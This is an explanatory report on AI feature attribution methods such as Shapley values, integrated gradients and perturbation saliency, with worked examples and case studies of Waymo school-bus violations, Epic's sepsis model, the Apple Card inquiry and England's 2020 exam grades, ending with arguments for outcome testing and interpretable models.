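# Why attribution methods are needed to explain the decisions of deployed AI agents in driving, healthcare, finance and education

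## What feature attribution is and how it is computed

Feature attribution methods estimate how much each input feature contributed to one of a model's outputs. A feature is a piece of information the model receives, such as a region of a camera image, a laboratory value, a missed payment or a test score. The methods assign each feature a number. If a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 34%, an attribution might assign 16 percentage points to missed payments and 8 to a short credit history. An image has thousands of features, so people usually view its attribution as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map.

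Attribution methods are needed because many models now in use are deep neural networks. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) observes that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a deep neural network is too complex to serve as one and needs a simpler stand-in. Attribution provides this stand-in for one output at a time, without changing the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that researchers have proposed dozens of methods over the last decade, which differ mainly in mathematical choices that users rarely see.

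### Deployed agents and the people who ask why

In this report, a deployed agent is an AI system in real use whose output is an action or triggers a decision. This includes a driving system that steers and brakes, a credit-scoring model whose score triggers a refusal under a lender's rule, and a large language model (LLM) that works through a task with software tools. International bodies often use a narrower definition. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), reserves the term "AI agent" for a system that senses its surroundings, acts on them partly on its own initiative, and can use tools to pursue a goal, so a credit-scoring model would not qualify.

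Many systems in hospitals, banks and schools only score or advise, and a person or a fixed rule acts on the output. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on a survey of British financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even when planned deployments were included. These figures cover only the firms that took part. An earlier edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), counted uses of AI instead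 of firms and found that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous.

An attribution explains only the model's output, even when a person or a rule makes the final decision. If a loan officer reads a default risk of 34% and refuses the loan, an attribution accounts for the 34% but not for anything else the officer weighed. If the bank automatically refuses loans above a fixed cut-off, the attribution still explains only the score, because the cut-off is a policy that someone at the bank chose.

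Four parties ask why a system produced its output. The developer, who builds the model, wants to find and fix faults. The operator is the hospital, bank, school or vehicle fleet that uses the system, including staff such as a doctor who has to decide whether to follow the system's output for a patient. The affected person wants to know what counted against them, whether the record was correct, and what they could change. A regulator wants to know whether the grounds for the decision were legal. The parties also need different kinds of explanation. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that an explanation clear to a data scientist may confuse a judge.

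### The Shapley value

The most common way to compute an attribution comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a method, now called the Shapley value, for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. A bill needs a majority, so no party can pass one alone, but any two can. The Shapley value therefore gives each party one third of the credit, despite the difference in seats.

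To apply this to a model, treat the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. One then needs to know what the model would output if only some of the features were present. Most models cannot run with blanks, so the analyst picks a reference input, a comparison case such as an average applicant, and fills each absent feature with the reference's value. Write $x$ for the real input, $x'$ for the reference input, $N$ for the set of all $d$ features and $S$ for the features present. The output with only $S$ present is

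$$v(S) = f(x_S,\; x'_{\bar S}),$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to a group of features $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The analyst switches the features from reference values to real values one at a time, in every order, and averages the change in output from switching each feature.

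A loan model with two features shows the whole calculation. The reference applicant has no missed payments and a long credit history, and the model predicts a default risk of 10%. With missed payments only, the prediction is 22%. With a short history only, it is 14%. The real applicant has both, and the prediction is 34%. Two features allow two orders:

| Order of switching | Missed payments add | Short history adds |
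|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 22 − 10 = 12 points | 34 − 22 = 12 points |
| Short history first | 34 − 14 = 20 points | 14 − 10 = 4 points |
| Average | 16 points | 8 points |

The two values sum to 24 points, the full rise from 10% to 34%. An average is necessary because, as the table shows, the two features add only 12 and 4 points alone, or 16 in total, and the other 8 arise only when both are present. Neither feature is more responsible for those 8 points, so the Shapley value assigns 4 to each.

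Four conditions justify the formula. Efficiency requires the values to sum to the difference between the output and the reference output. Symmetry means that two features that make the same difference to every group get the same value. Nullity means that a feature that never makes a difference gets zero. Linearity means that if a lender adds the outputs of two models, their attributions also add. Shapley proved that only his values meet all four conditions. Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula for machine learning from a slightly different list, which includes consistency. This condition requires that a feature's value not fall if a change to the model makes the feature matter at least as much in every combination. They named their framework SHAP.

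The proof determines the division only once $v(S)$ has been defined. The loan example uses a single reference applicant. An analyst can also average the model's output over many reference applicants or, as Lundberg and Lee did in their definition, over people who share the applicant's values for the features in $S$. Each choice gives a different set of Shapley values for the same prediction, which explains the title of *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019).

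Shapley values are hard to compute exactly when a model has many features, because each added feature doubles the number of combinations. Two features make four combinations, and twenty make more than a million. Software therefore estimates the values, for example by sampling some of the orders at random. Another shortcut builds on an older method, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs on many altered copies of one input and uses the coefficients as the attributions. Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular weighting of the altered copies makes this regression return Shapley values, a method they called Kernel SHAP. If the model being explained is itself linear and its features vary independently, no estimation is necessary, because the value of feature $i$ is its weight times the difference between the applicant's figure and the average, $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$.

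### Integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a different calculation, because a computer can obtain their gradient with little computation. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes by a tiny amount. Using the gradient at the input to measure importance can give no credit to a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one feature that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature would get no credit, although it alone moved the output from 0 to 1.

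Their remedy was to collect gradients along the whole way from the reference input to the real one. Integrated gradients gives feature $i$ the value

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The network gets the reference input at $\alpha = 0$, the real input at $\alpha = 1$, and a blend of the two in between, with every feature blended in the same proportion. The integral averages the gradient over these blends, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the difference between the feature's real and reference values. In the flat-topped example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. The difference is 2, so the feature gets a value of 1, which is the whole change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the reference for photographs,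 since a network that recognises objects gives it a score near zero.

As with the Shapley value, the contributions sum to the difference between the two outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. They note that it matters most when people use the model's score as a number, for example to set an insurance premium, and less when they use it only to pick the top label.

Integrated gradients requires values between "no missed payments" and "missed payments", so in the loan example we let $m$ (missed payments) and $h$ (short history) run from 0 to 1. The simplest smooth function through the four predictions is $f(m,h) = 10 + 12m + 4h + 8mh$. Its gradient for missed payments is $12 + 8h$, which averages 16 along the path, and its gradient for short history is $4 + 8m$, which averages 8. The two methods give the same attributions in this example.

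Integrated gradients and the Shapley value do not always agree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two features, which are both 0 in the reference and are 1 and 3 in the input. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives the first feature all the credit because it is always the smaller one along the straight path from the reference to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature half the credit because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

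They argued for integrated gradients partly because it takes less computation. It needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, whereas switching the features of a 100-by-100-pixel image one at a time, in even a single order, takes 10,000 runs of the network. They also claimed that it is the only method in its class that treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) has since set out four lists of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a stated class.

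### Perturbation saliency for an agent that acts

A credit model outputs one number. An agent that acts usually outputs a probability for each available action, its action distribution, and picks from that. Perturbation saliency is a direct way to explain such an agent: alter one part of the input, run the agent again, and measure how far the action distribution has moved. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ given the input $s$, and $s^{(i)}$ is the same input with part $i$ altered, then the score of part $i$ is

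$$S_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \bigl(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s^{(i)})\bigr)^2.$$

A driving system approaching a crossing might assign probabilities of 0.80 to braking, 0.15 to holding speed and 0.05 to steering left. An analyst blurs the patch of the camera image that contains a pedestrian, and the probabilities change to 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. The patch's score is half the sum of the squared differences, 0.665 / 2, or about 0.33. When she restores that patch and blurs a billboard instead, the probabilities barely change, to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, and the billboard scores 0.0004. Repeating this for every patch produces a saliency map.

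Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) introduced a version of this calculation for agents that play video games in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They blurred parts of the image instead of blacking them out, because a grey or black square adds its own edges and colours, and a network may react to those. They altered only the current frame, not earlier ones. They measured the change in the network's raw scores for the actions, before these are turned into probabilities, because this produced sharper maps. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) restates the measure in terms of the action distribution, as above.

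The formula squares every difference, so the score does not show whether the pedestrian made braking more or less likely. It also counts parts of the image that only shift probability between holding speed and steering left, even if the question was why the car braked. Puri and colleagues therefore proposed a score for the chosen action. They first calculate the drop in that action's probability, $\Delta p$. They then measure how much the alteration changes the relative probabilities of the remaining actions, using $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The factor $K = 1/(1 + D_{KL})$ is close to 1 when those relative probabilities barely change. The score is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and $K$, $2K\Delta p/(K + \Delta p)$, which is low if either is low. In the driving example, the pedestrian scores 0.74 and the billboard 0.04.

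Perturbation scores also need not sum to the total change in the prediction. In the loan example, the real applicant's risk is 34%, which is 24 points above the reference. Resetting only the missed payments to their reference value lowers the risk by 20 points, and resetting only the short history lowers it by 12. These scores sum to 32 points rather than 24 because each includes the 8 points that depend on both features.

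Shapley values can also be used for agents that act, once the analyst has chosen which quantity to divide among the features. Beechey and colleagues separate the agent's behaviour (the probability of an action) from its outcomes (the reward it can expect to collect over time). In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each feature's Shapley value for behaviour is its share of the change in an action's probability between knowing none of the features and knowing all of them. A feature can strongly affect which action the agent chooses but contribute little to the expected reward.

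### Other things that people call an explanation

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Unlike an attribution of the score, it depends on the cut-off. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a prediction above 20%. Without missed payments, the applicant's prediction would be 14% and she would get the loan. With a longer history alone, it would be 22% and she would still be refused. If the lender raised the cut-off to 25%, either change would be enough, but the attributions would still be 16 and 8. She also cannot work out the effect of a change from the attribution, since clearing her missed payments would lower the prediction by 20 points, not 16.

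Both kinds of statement are about the model. Attributing 16 points of a predicted risk to missed payments does not establish that missed payments cause people to default, or that an applicant who pays off her arrears becomes a safer borrower. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure association relative to a chosen reference, and that interpreting the results causally requires further assumptions about how the data were generated, which authors rarely state.

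Training-data attribution credits a model's output to the examples the model learned from. It estimates how the 34% would have differed if the developer had left certain past borrowers out of the training data. This could lead her to a batch of mislabelled records, which attribution to the applicant's own features would not reveal. A related idea is to build a system that decides by precedent. *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) describes one designed with healthcare in mind. The system represents a patient's situation under each candidate treatment as a weighted mixture of past cases, applies the same weights to the outcomes of those cases, and picks the treatment with the best estimate. A doctor can then inspect the cases. This system calculates its decisions directly from past cases, whereas training-data attribution traces their influence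 on an ordinary model afterwards.

Stated reasoning is text in which a system gives reasons for its own output. For example, an LLM that assesses loans may refuse an application and add a sentence about missed payments. Some driving systems also produce such text. A driving vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images into text and a planned path for the car. The text is another output of the model, produced without altering an input or comparing two predictions. Whether it matches what influenced the decision has to be established separately.

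Feature attribution is less necessary for an interpretable model, because a person can read and check the model's whole calculation. The standard example is a points table that adds a fixed number for each missed payment.

### Faithful and plausible, trust and reliance

An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually changed the model's output, and plausible if it sounds right to the person reading it. The two can differ most when a model relies on a shortcut, an input pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on the decision. For example, a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays might depend on a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its films. A saliency map that highlighted the lungs would then be plausible but unfaithful. The faithful map would highlight the corner, which would look absurd to a radiologist.

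Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, give a testable version of faithfulness. Keeping the features with high attribution should lead the model to the same output, and removing them should prevent it. For the X-ray model, researchers can test this by covering the corner of the film and running the model again. Asking people whether a map makes sense tests plausibility instead. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, complained that most evaluations of saliency maps for acting agents had relied on this kind of subjective judgement about which features "should" matter.

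Trust and appropriate reliance differ in a similar way. Trust is an attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, whereas appropriate reliance is the behaviour of following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Authors often conflate the two, as Zuo and colleagues do when they write that their maps help users "calibrate appropriate trust".

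Suppose a diagnostic system is right on 85 scans out of 100. A radiologist who always follows it gets 85 right. A colleague who follows it on those 85 and corrects it on the other 15 gets all 100 right. The two may well give the same answers on a trust questionnaire. A third radiologist, who distrusts the system and overrules it on 30 scans where it was right, does worse than if she had accepted every result without looking at an explanation.

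## Why attribution is thought necessary in driving, healthcare, finance and education

### The argument in steps

In the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee claim that knowing why a model made a prediction can matter as much as the prediction's accuracy. The best argument for this starts with the fact that a model can base the same correct output on sound or unsound inputs.

Suppose a hospital's model raises an alert when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One version relies on low blood pressure, and another relies on whether a doctor has already ordered antibiotics. If every patient in the hospital's records has either both features or neither, the two versions raise the same alerts and so get the same accuracy score.

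Let $x_1$ be 1 if the patient has low blood pressure and $x_2$ be 1 if a doctor has ordered antibiotics. Each is 0 otherwise. An output of 1 is a full alert. The table compares three models. The reference input for the Shapley values is a patient with neither feature.

| Model | Both features | Low pressure only | Antibiotic order only | Shapley values with both features (pressure, order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
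| $f = x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| $g = x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| $h = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½, ½ |

The hospital's records contain only patients with both features and patients with neither. All three models output 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, so no accuracy test on those records can distinguish the models, even though their attributions differ.

The inputs a model relies on determine how it behaves when conditions change. Suppose the hospital sells its model to another hospital, where doctors wait for a laboratory result before prescribing antibiotics. Patients there often have low blood pressure but no antibiotic order. For these patients, model $f$ still raises the alert, $g$ does not, and $h$ gives half a warning. The second hospital could not have predicted this from the accuracy score measured at the first.

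The right response to a model's output depends on which inputs produced it, so anyone who has to act on the output, overrule it, contest it or repair the model needs to know those inputs. If an alert comes from a blood pressure reading that a doctor missed, she should go to the patient, but if it comes from her own antibiotic order, she has learned nothing new. A developer who knows that the model relies on antibiotic orders can remove that feature and retrain. A person who disputes a decision gains little by correcting an entry that had no effect on it.

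The conclusion is about knowledge of the inputs, which people can also get without an attribution method. The developer of model $g$ could read its formula. A tester who suspected that the antibiotic order affected the output could run the model with and without it, as in the middle columns of the table. With attribution software, nobody has to suspect a particular feature beforehand, which is an advantage when a model has thousands of features.

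The argument for attribution also assumes that attributions are accurate and that the people who receive them will use them well. Experiments on trust and reliance have tested the second assumption. The argument is strongest when someone must act on a single decision before there have been enough failures to reveal a pattern.

### Driving: Waymo and stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025 the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car with no safety operator on board stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, near children getting off.

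A video of this does not show what went wrong. The car might have failed to recognise the bus or the stop arm, or it might have recognised both and given priority to something else, and each fault needs a different repair.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator NHTSA, describes a fault its engineers found in how its cars set priorities. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid blocking certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. A saliency map that highlighted the bus would not have distinguished this fault from correct driving, because the bus affects the car's behaviour in both cases.

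The engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in how often Waymo cars passed extended stop arms. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all affected cars so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions.

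Violations continued after the update. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that, according to the school district in Austin, Texas, Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of the violations that the district cited as evidence against the update may have involved cars still running the old software. On 20 November, for example, it complained of five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November, when the update had only begun to reach the fleet. The old software cannot explain the violations in December and January.

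The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had completed further updates and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo declined. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests with two cars. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

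One of the January violations had a cause outside the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, described it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

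The assistant's answer was an input to the car's decision, as the camera images were, so an attribution restricted to the images would leave it out. If engineers looked only at the car's perception, they could spend weeks on software that had correctly stopped the car. Once they know about the answer, they can change how assistants see the scene or bar assistants from overriding a stop for a school bus. The NTSB drew on video evidence and reported the wording of the exchange. It has not yet determined the probable cause, so the wrong answer may be only part of the cause.

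NHTSA had asked Waymo for this kind of information a month earlier, in a letter of 3 December. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required video of each incident, renderings of the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go, and a brief explanation of the decision behind each collision or possible traffic violation. Where the video did not fully account for the car's behaviour, Waymo had to add views showing the "elements that influenced the ADS decision-making" (ADS means automated driving system). Other questions covered causes and the role of remote assistance. NHTSA thus wanted to know what had influenced individual decisions, but it did not ask for a numerical score for each feature, and Waymo could answer with recordings and internal data.

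On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to the regulator's filing as cited in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo said it had completed a software fix. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports.

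A recall query is the start of an inquiry, and the fact that most of the incidents came after the fix does not show that the fix made no difference. Waymo's cars ran the faulty release widely for about two months, from mid-September to mid-November 2025, whereas almost a year had passed since the fix when the query opened. Most incidents could fall in the longer period even if the rate per bus encounter had dropped. The later incidents might come from the old fault, from wrong answers by remote assistants, or from something nobody has yet identified. Waymo needs to know the cause before it can repair the system, and NHTSA needs to know it before it can judge the repair.

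Waymo faced similar uncertainty in another recall, in June 2026, after its cars drove at speed into motorway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have put too much priority on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zones, or both. Better recognition would not help a car that had recognised the zone but entered it to avoid something else.

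### Healthcare: the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to many American hospitals, has a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from their record and alerts staff when the risk is high. More than half of US hospitals use the model, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A doctor who receives an alert needs to know whether it is based on something she has missed.

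University of Michigan researchers tested the model on patients at their own hospital and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. It also raised alerts on nearly one patient in five. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis or developed it during their stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

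These figures showed that the model performed poorly in that hospital, but not why. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) came closer to examining the model's inputs by studying when it made its predictions. They used AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

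The AUROC was 0.62 when the researchers counted predictions made before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, but doctors had already recognised the illness in some of these cases. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had recognised the illness, the AUROC fell to 0.47. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 (4.9%) of the hospitalisations studied, so the result was not based on only a few cases.

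Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, thought that some of the model's inputs probably reflected doctors' own suspicion of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) cites blood cultures and antibiotics, which patients do not receive until they show symptoms. A model that uses such data can score well by picking up what doctors already suspect, but its alert then comes too late to help doctors.

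The fall in AUROC does not prove this. Sepsis is probably easier to detect late, when patients are sicker, so a model that used only vital signs might also do worse on early predictions. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how much the orders and treatments contributed to the scores. If they contributed a lot, a hospital could discount alerts that followed an antibiotic order, or ask Epic to remove that feature.

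Company documents obtained by the medical news outlet STAT gave more direct evidence about the inputs. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic was relying less on doctors' antibiotic orders to flag sepsis, adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

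*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the original model as a penalised regression with fixed coefficients, so anyone with the coefficients and the average patient's values could calculate each feature's contribution to the weighted sum by hand. The main obstacle for outsiders was that the model was proprietary. Version 2, which Epic released in November 2022, is harder to interpret because it combines many decision trees. Its features still include medication administration and procedures, so doctors' own actions can affect its score.

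The accuracy of the first version varied widely from place to place, as expected if its inputs depended on local practice. External validations found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Differences between patients also affect accuracy, and Malcom reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

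Version 2 appears to discriminate better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and staff faced many false alarms.

Epic has disputed that such scores measure the model's value. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a spokesperson said that several organisations had studied the same model in other clinical workflows and published on its benefits for patients. Epic (2021) had earlier pointed to an independent study in which the system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. The system could have these effects even if its alerts partly reflect what doctors already suspect, because an alert can prompt a nurse or a second doctor to act on a suspicion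 that a colleague has entered in the record. A hospital can measure directly whether the model helps its patients, but a doctor at the bedside has to interpret a single alert.

### Finance: the Apple Card

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple had launched the card that year with Goldman Sachs, whose bank set the limits. His complaint spread quickly, and other customers described similar experiences. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates lenders in the state, opened an inquiry.

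The couple wanted to know why their limits differed. The regulator had to find out whether the bank had treated women worse than men.

In *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes.

Attributions for individual applicants could not have replaced this comparison. Goldman Sachs said it did not know applicants' gender when it made credit decisions. A feature that a model does not receive gets no attribution, but other features can stand in for it. If women in a lender's data have shorter credit histories on average, a model that penalises short histories will give them lower limits on average, even without any input for gender. The attributions would correctly assign the effect to credit history,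 but someone would still have to compare many applicants to find out whether men and women fared differently and whether legitimate differences in credit explained the gap.

The department also reviewed the individual complaints, and in each case the bank could identify the factors behind its decision, such as credit score, income, existing debt and missed payments. The department explained that people who share finances can have different credit profiles. For example, someone who uses a spouse's credit card as an authorised user may wrongly assume that lenders consider both spouses equally creditworthy.

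An applicant who knew this could check her credit report for errors, ask the bank to reconsider, or build a credit history in her own name. But when customers first complained, the bank had not explained to them clearly enough the reasons it gave the regulator. The department found no unlawful discrimination, but it did find that poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency had undermined people's trust in the decisions.

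The inquiry supports the view that applicants need the reasons for a decision, even when the decision is lawful. It is weaker evidence that lenders cannot produce those reasons, because the bank already had the relevant factors on file and the regulator obtained them on request.

### Education: England's 2020 exam grades

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Teachers instead submitted a grade for each pupil in each subject and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual, the exams regulator, worried that teachers' grades would be too generous, so it used a statistical model to calculate the final grades.

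Ofqual published the method on 13 August, the day pupils received their A-level results, in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications in summer 2020* (2020). For most classes, the model first predicted what share of pupils at school $j$ should get grade $k$:

$$P_{kj} = (1 - r_j)\,c_{kj} + r_j\,(c_{kj} + q_{kj} - p_{kj}).$$

Here $c_{kj}$ is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years. The model used pupils' results in earlier exams to predict a share for this year's class, $q_{kj}$, and for the school's previous classes, $p_{kj}$. The difference between the two predictions adjusts $c_{kj}$ for a stronger or weaker class. The fraction of this year's pupils whose earlier results were available is $r_j$. The formula simplifies to $c_{kj} + r_j(q_{kj} - p_{kj})$. Ofqual then allocated the grades in the order that teachers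 had ranked the pupils.

At a hypothetical school, 10% of past pupils got the top grade. Earlier exam results predict that 25% of this year's class should get it, compared with 15% of previous classes, and the school has earlier results for 80% of the class. The predicted share is 10 + 0.8 × (25 − 15) = 18%, or 9 pupils in a class of 50. At a second school, 30% of past pupils did and the other figures are the same, so the predicted share is 38%, or 19 pupils. Before any final national adjustments, the pupil ranked twelfth gets the top grade at the second school but not at the first, even if the two have done identical work.

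The inputs Ofqual used depended on class size. For very small classes it used the teachers' grades, because a few past pupils are a poor basis for a prediction. For somewhat larger classes it combined the teachers' grades with the model. In large classes, a pupil's rank affected the final result but the teacher's grade did not. This favoured private schools, which more often have small classes.

About 39% of A-level grades in England were lower than those teachers had submitted, so pupils could see that something had lowered their results. Once the formula was published, anyone with a school's figures could work out why without an attribution method, by changing one term and recalculating the grades. However, the formula was published too late for pupils to object before the grades affected their university places.

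Knowing the inputs also changed what a pupil could reasonably contest. If Ofqual had used an incorrect past exam result for her, she could have asked for a correction. But a strong pupil at a school with weak past results might find that every figure was accurate and object instead to the rule that let former pupils' results limit her grade. Pupils protested against that rule, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned it, letting pupils keep the teacher's grade wherever it was higher than the calculated one.

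## The case for outcome testing or interpretable models instead

Pupils could check Ofqual's grades without an attribution method because Ofqual had published its formula. Some researchers conclude that high-stakes decisions should come only from models that people can read this way. Others would accept an opaque model if its developer or operator can prove it works. Both groups doubt that explaining an opaque model after the fact protects anyone.

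### Judging a system by its results

The main argument for outcome testing comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism remains uncertain. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers had expected to protect them, but they developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group.

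On this view, a hospital should treat a diagnostic model much as it treats a drug. It should test the model on patients like its own, use it only for the task it was shown to do well, and keep measuring its performance afterwards. If an opaque model misses fewer tumours than an interpretable one, choosing the interpretable one for its explanations harms patients.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, apply this argument to decisions about individual patients. A heat map over a chest X-ray may highlight part of a lung, but the doctor still has to guess whether the network responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or something irrelevant in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues regard thorough validation, both at the developer's own site and elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from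 explanations, and they caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable. Some clinicians seem to share this preference. *To explain or not to explain?* reviews the argument that health professionals would rather have useful information from a trustworthy source than a complete account of how the source arrived at it.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certification system in which expert panels would test a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, document its performance under controlled conditions, and keep audit trails of its accuracy in different settings. Patients could then rely on a certified model as they do on prescribed acetaminophen (paracetamol), whose mechanism scientists still do not fully understand.

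Some critics of attribution methods also argue that explaining an opaque model is self-defeating, because the explanation is a second model that stands in for the first. In their view, if the second model matches the first completely, the first was never opaque. If it doesn't, a third model is needed to explain how the two differ, then a fourth, and so on without end.

An attribution can be incomplete and still answer a particular question correctly, and a developer can check it by altering the input and running the model again. The argument that an incomplete explanation needs a second one to explain its omissions would also apply to street maps, which omit most of a city but are useful to a driver if the streets on her route are in the right place.

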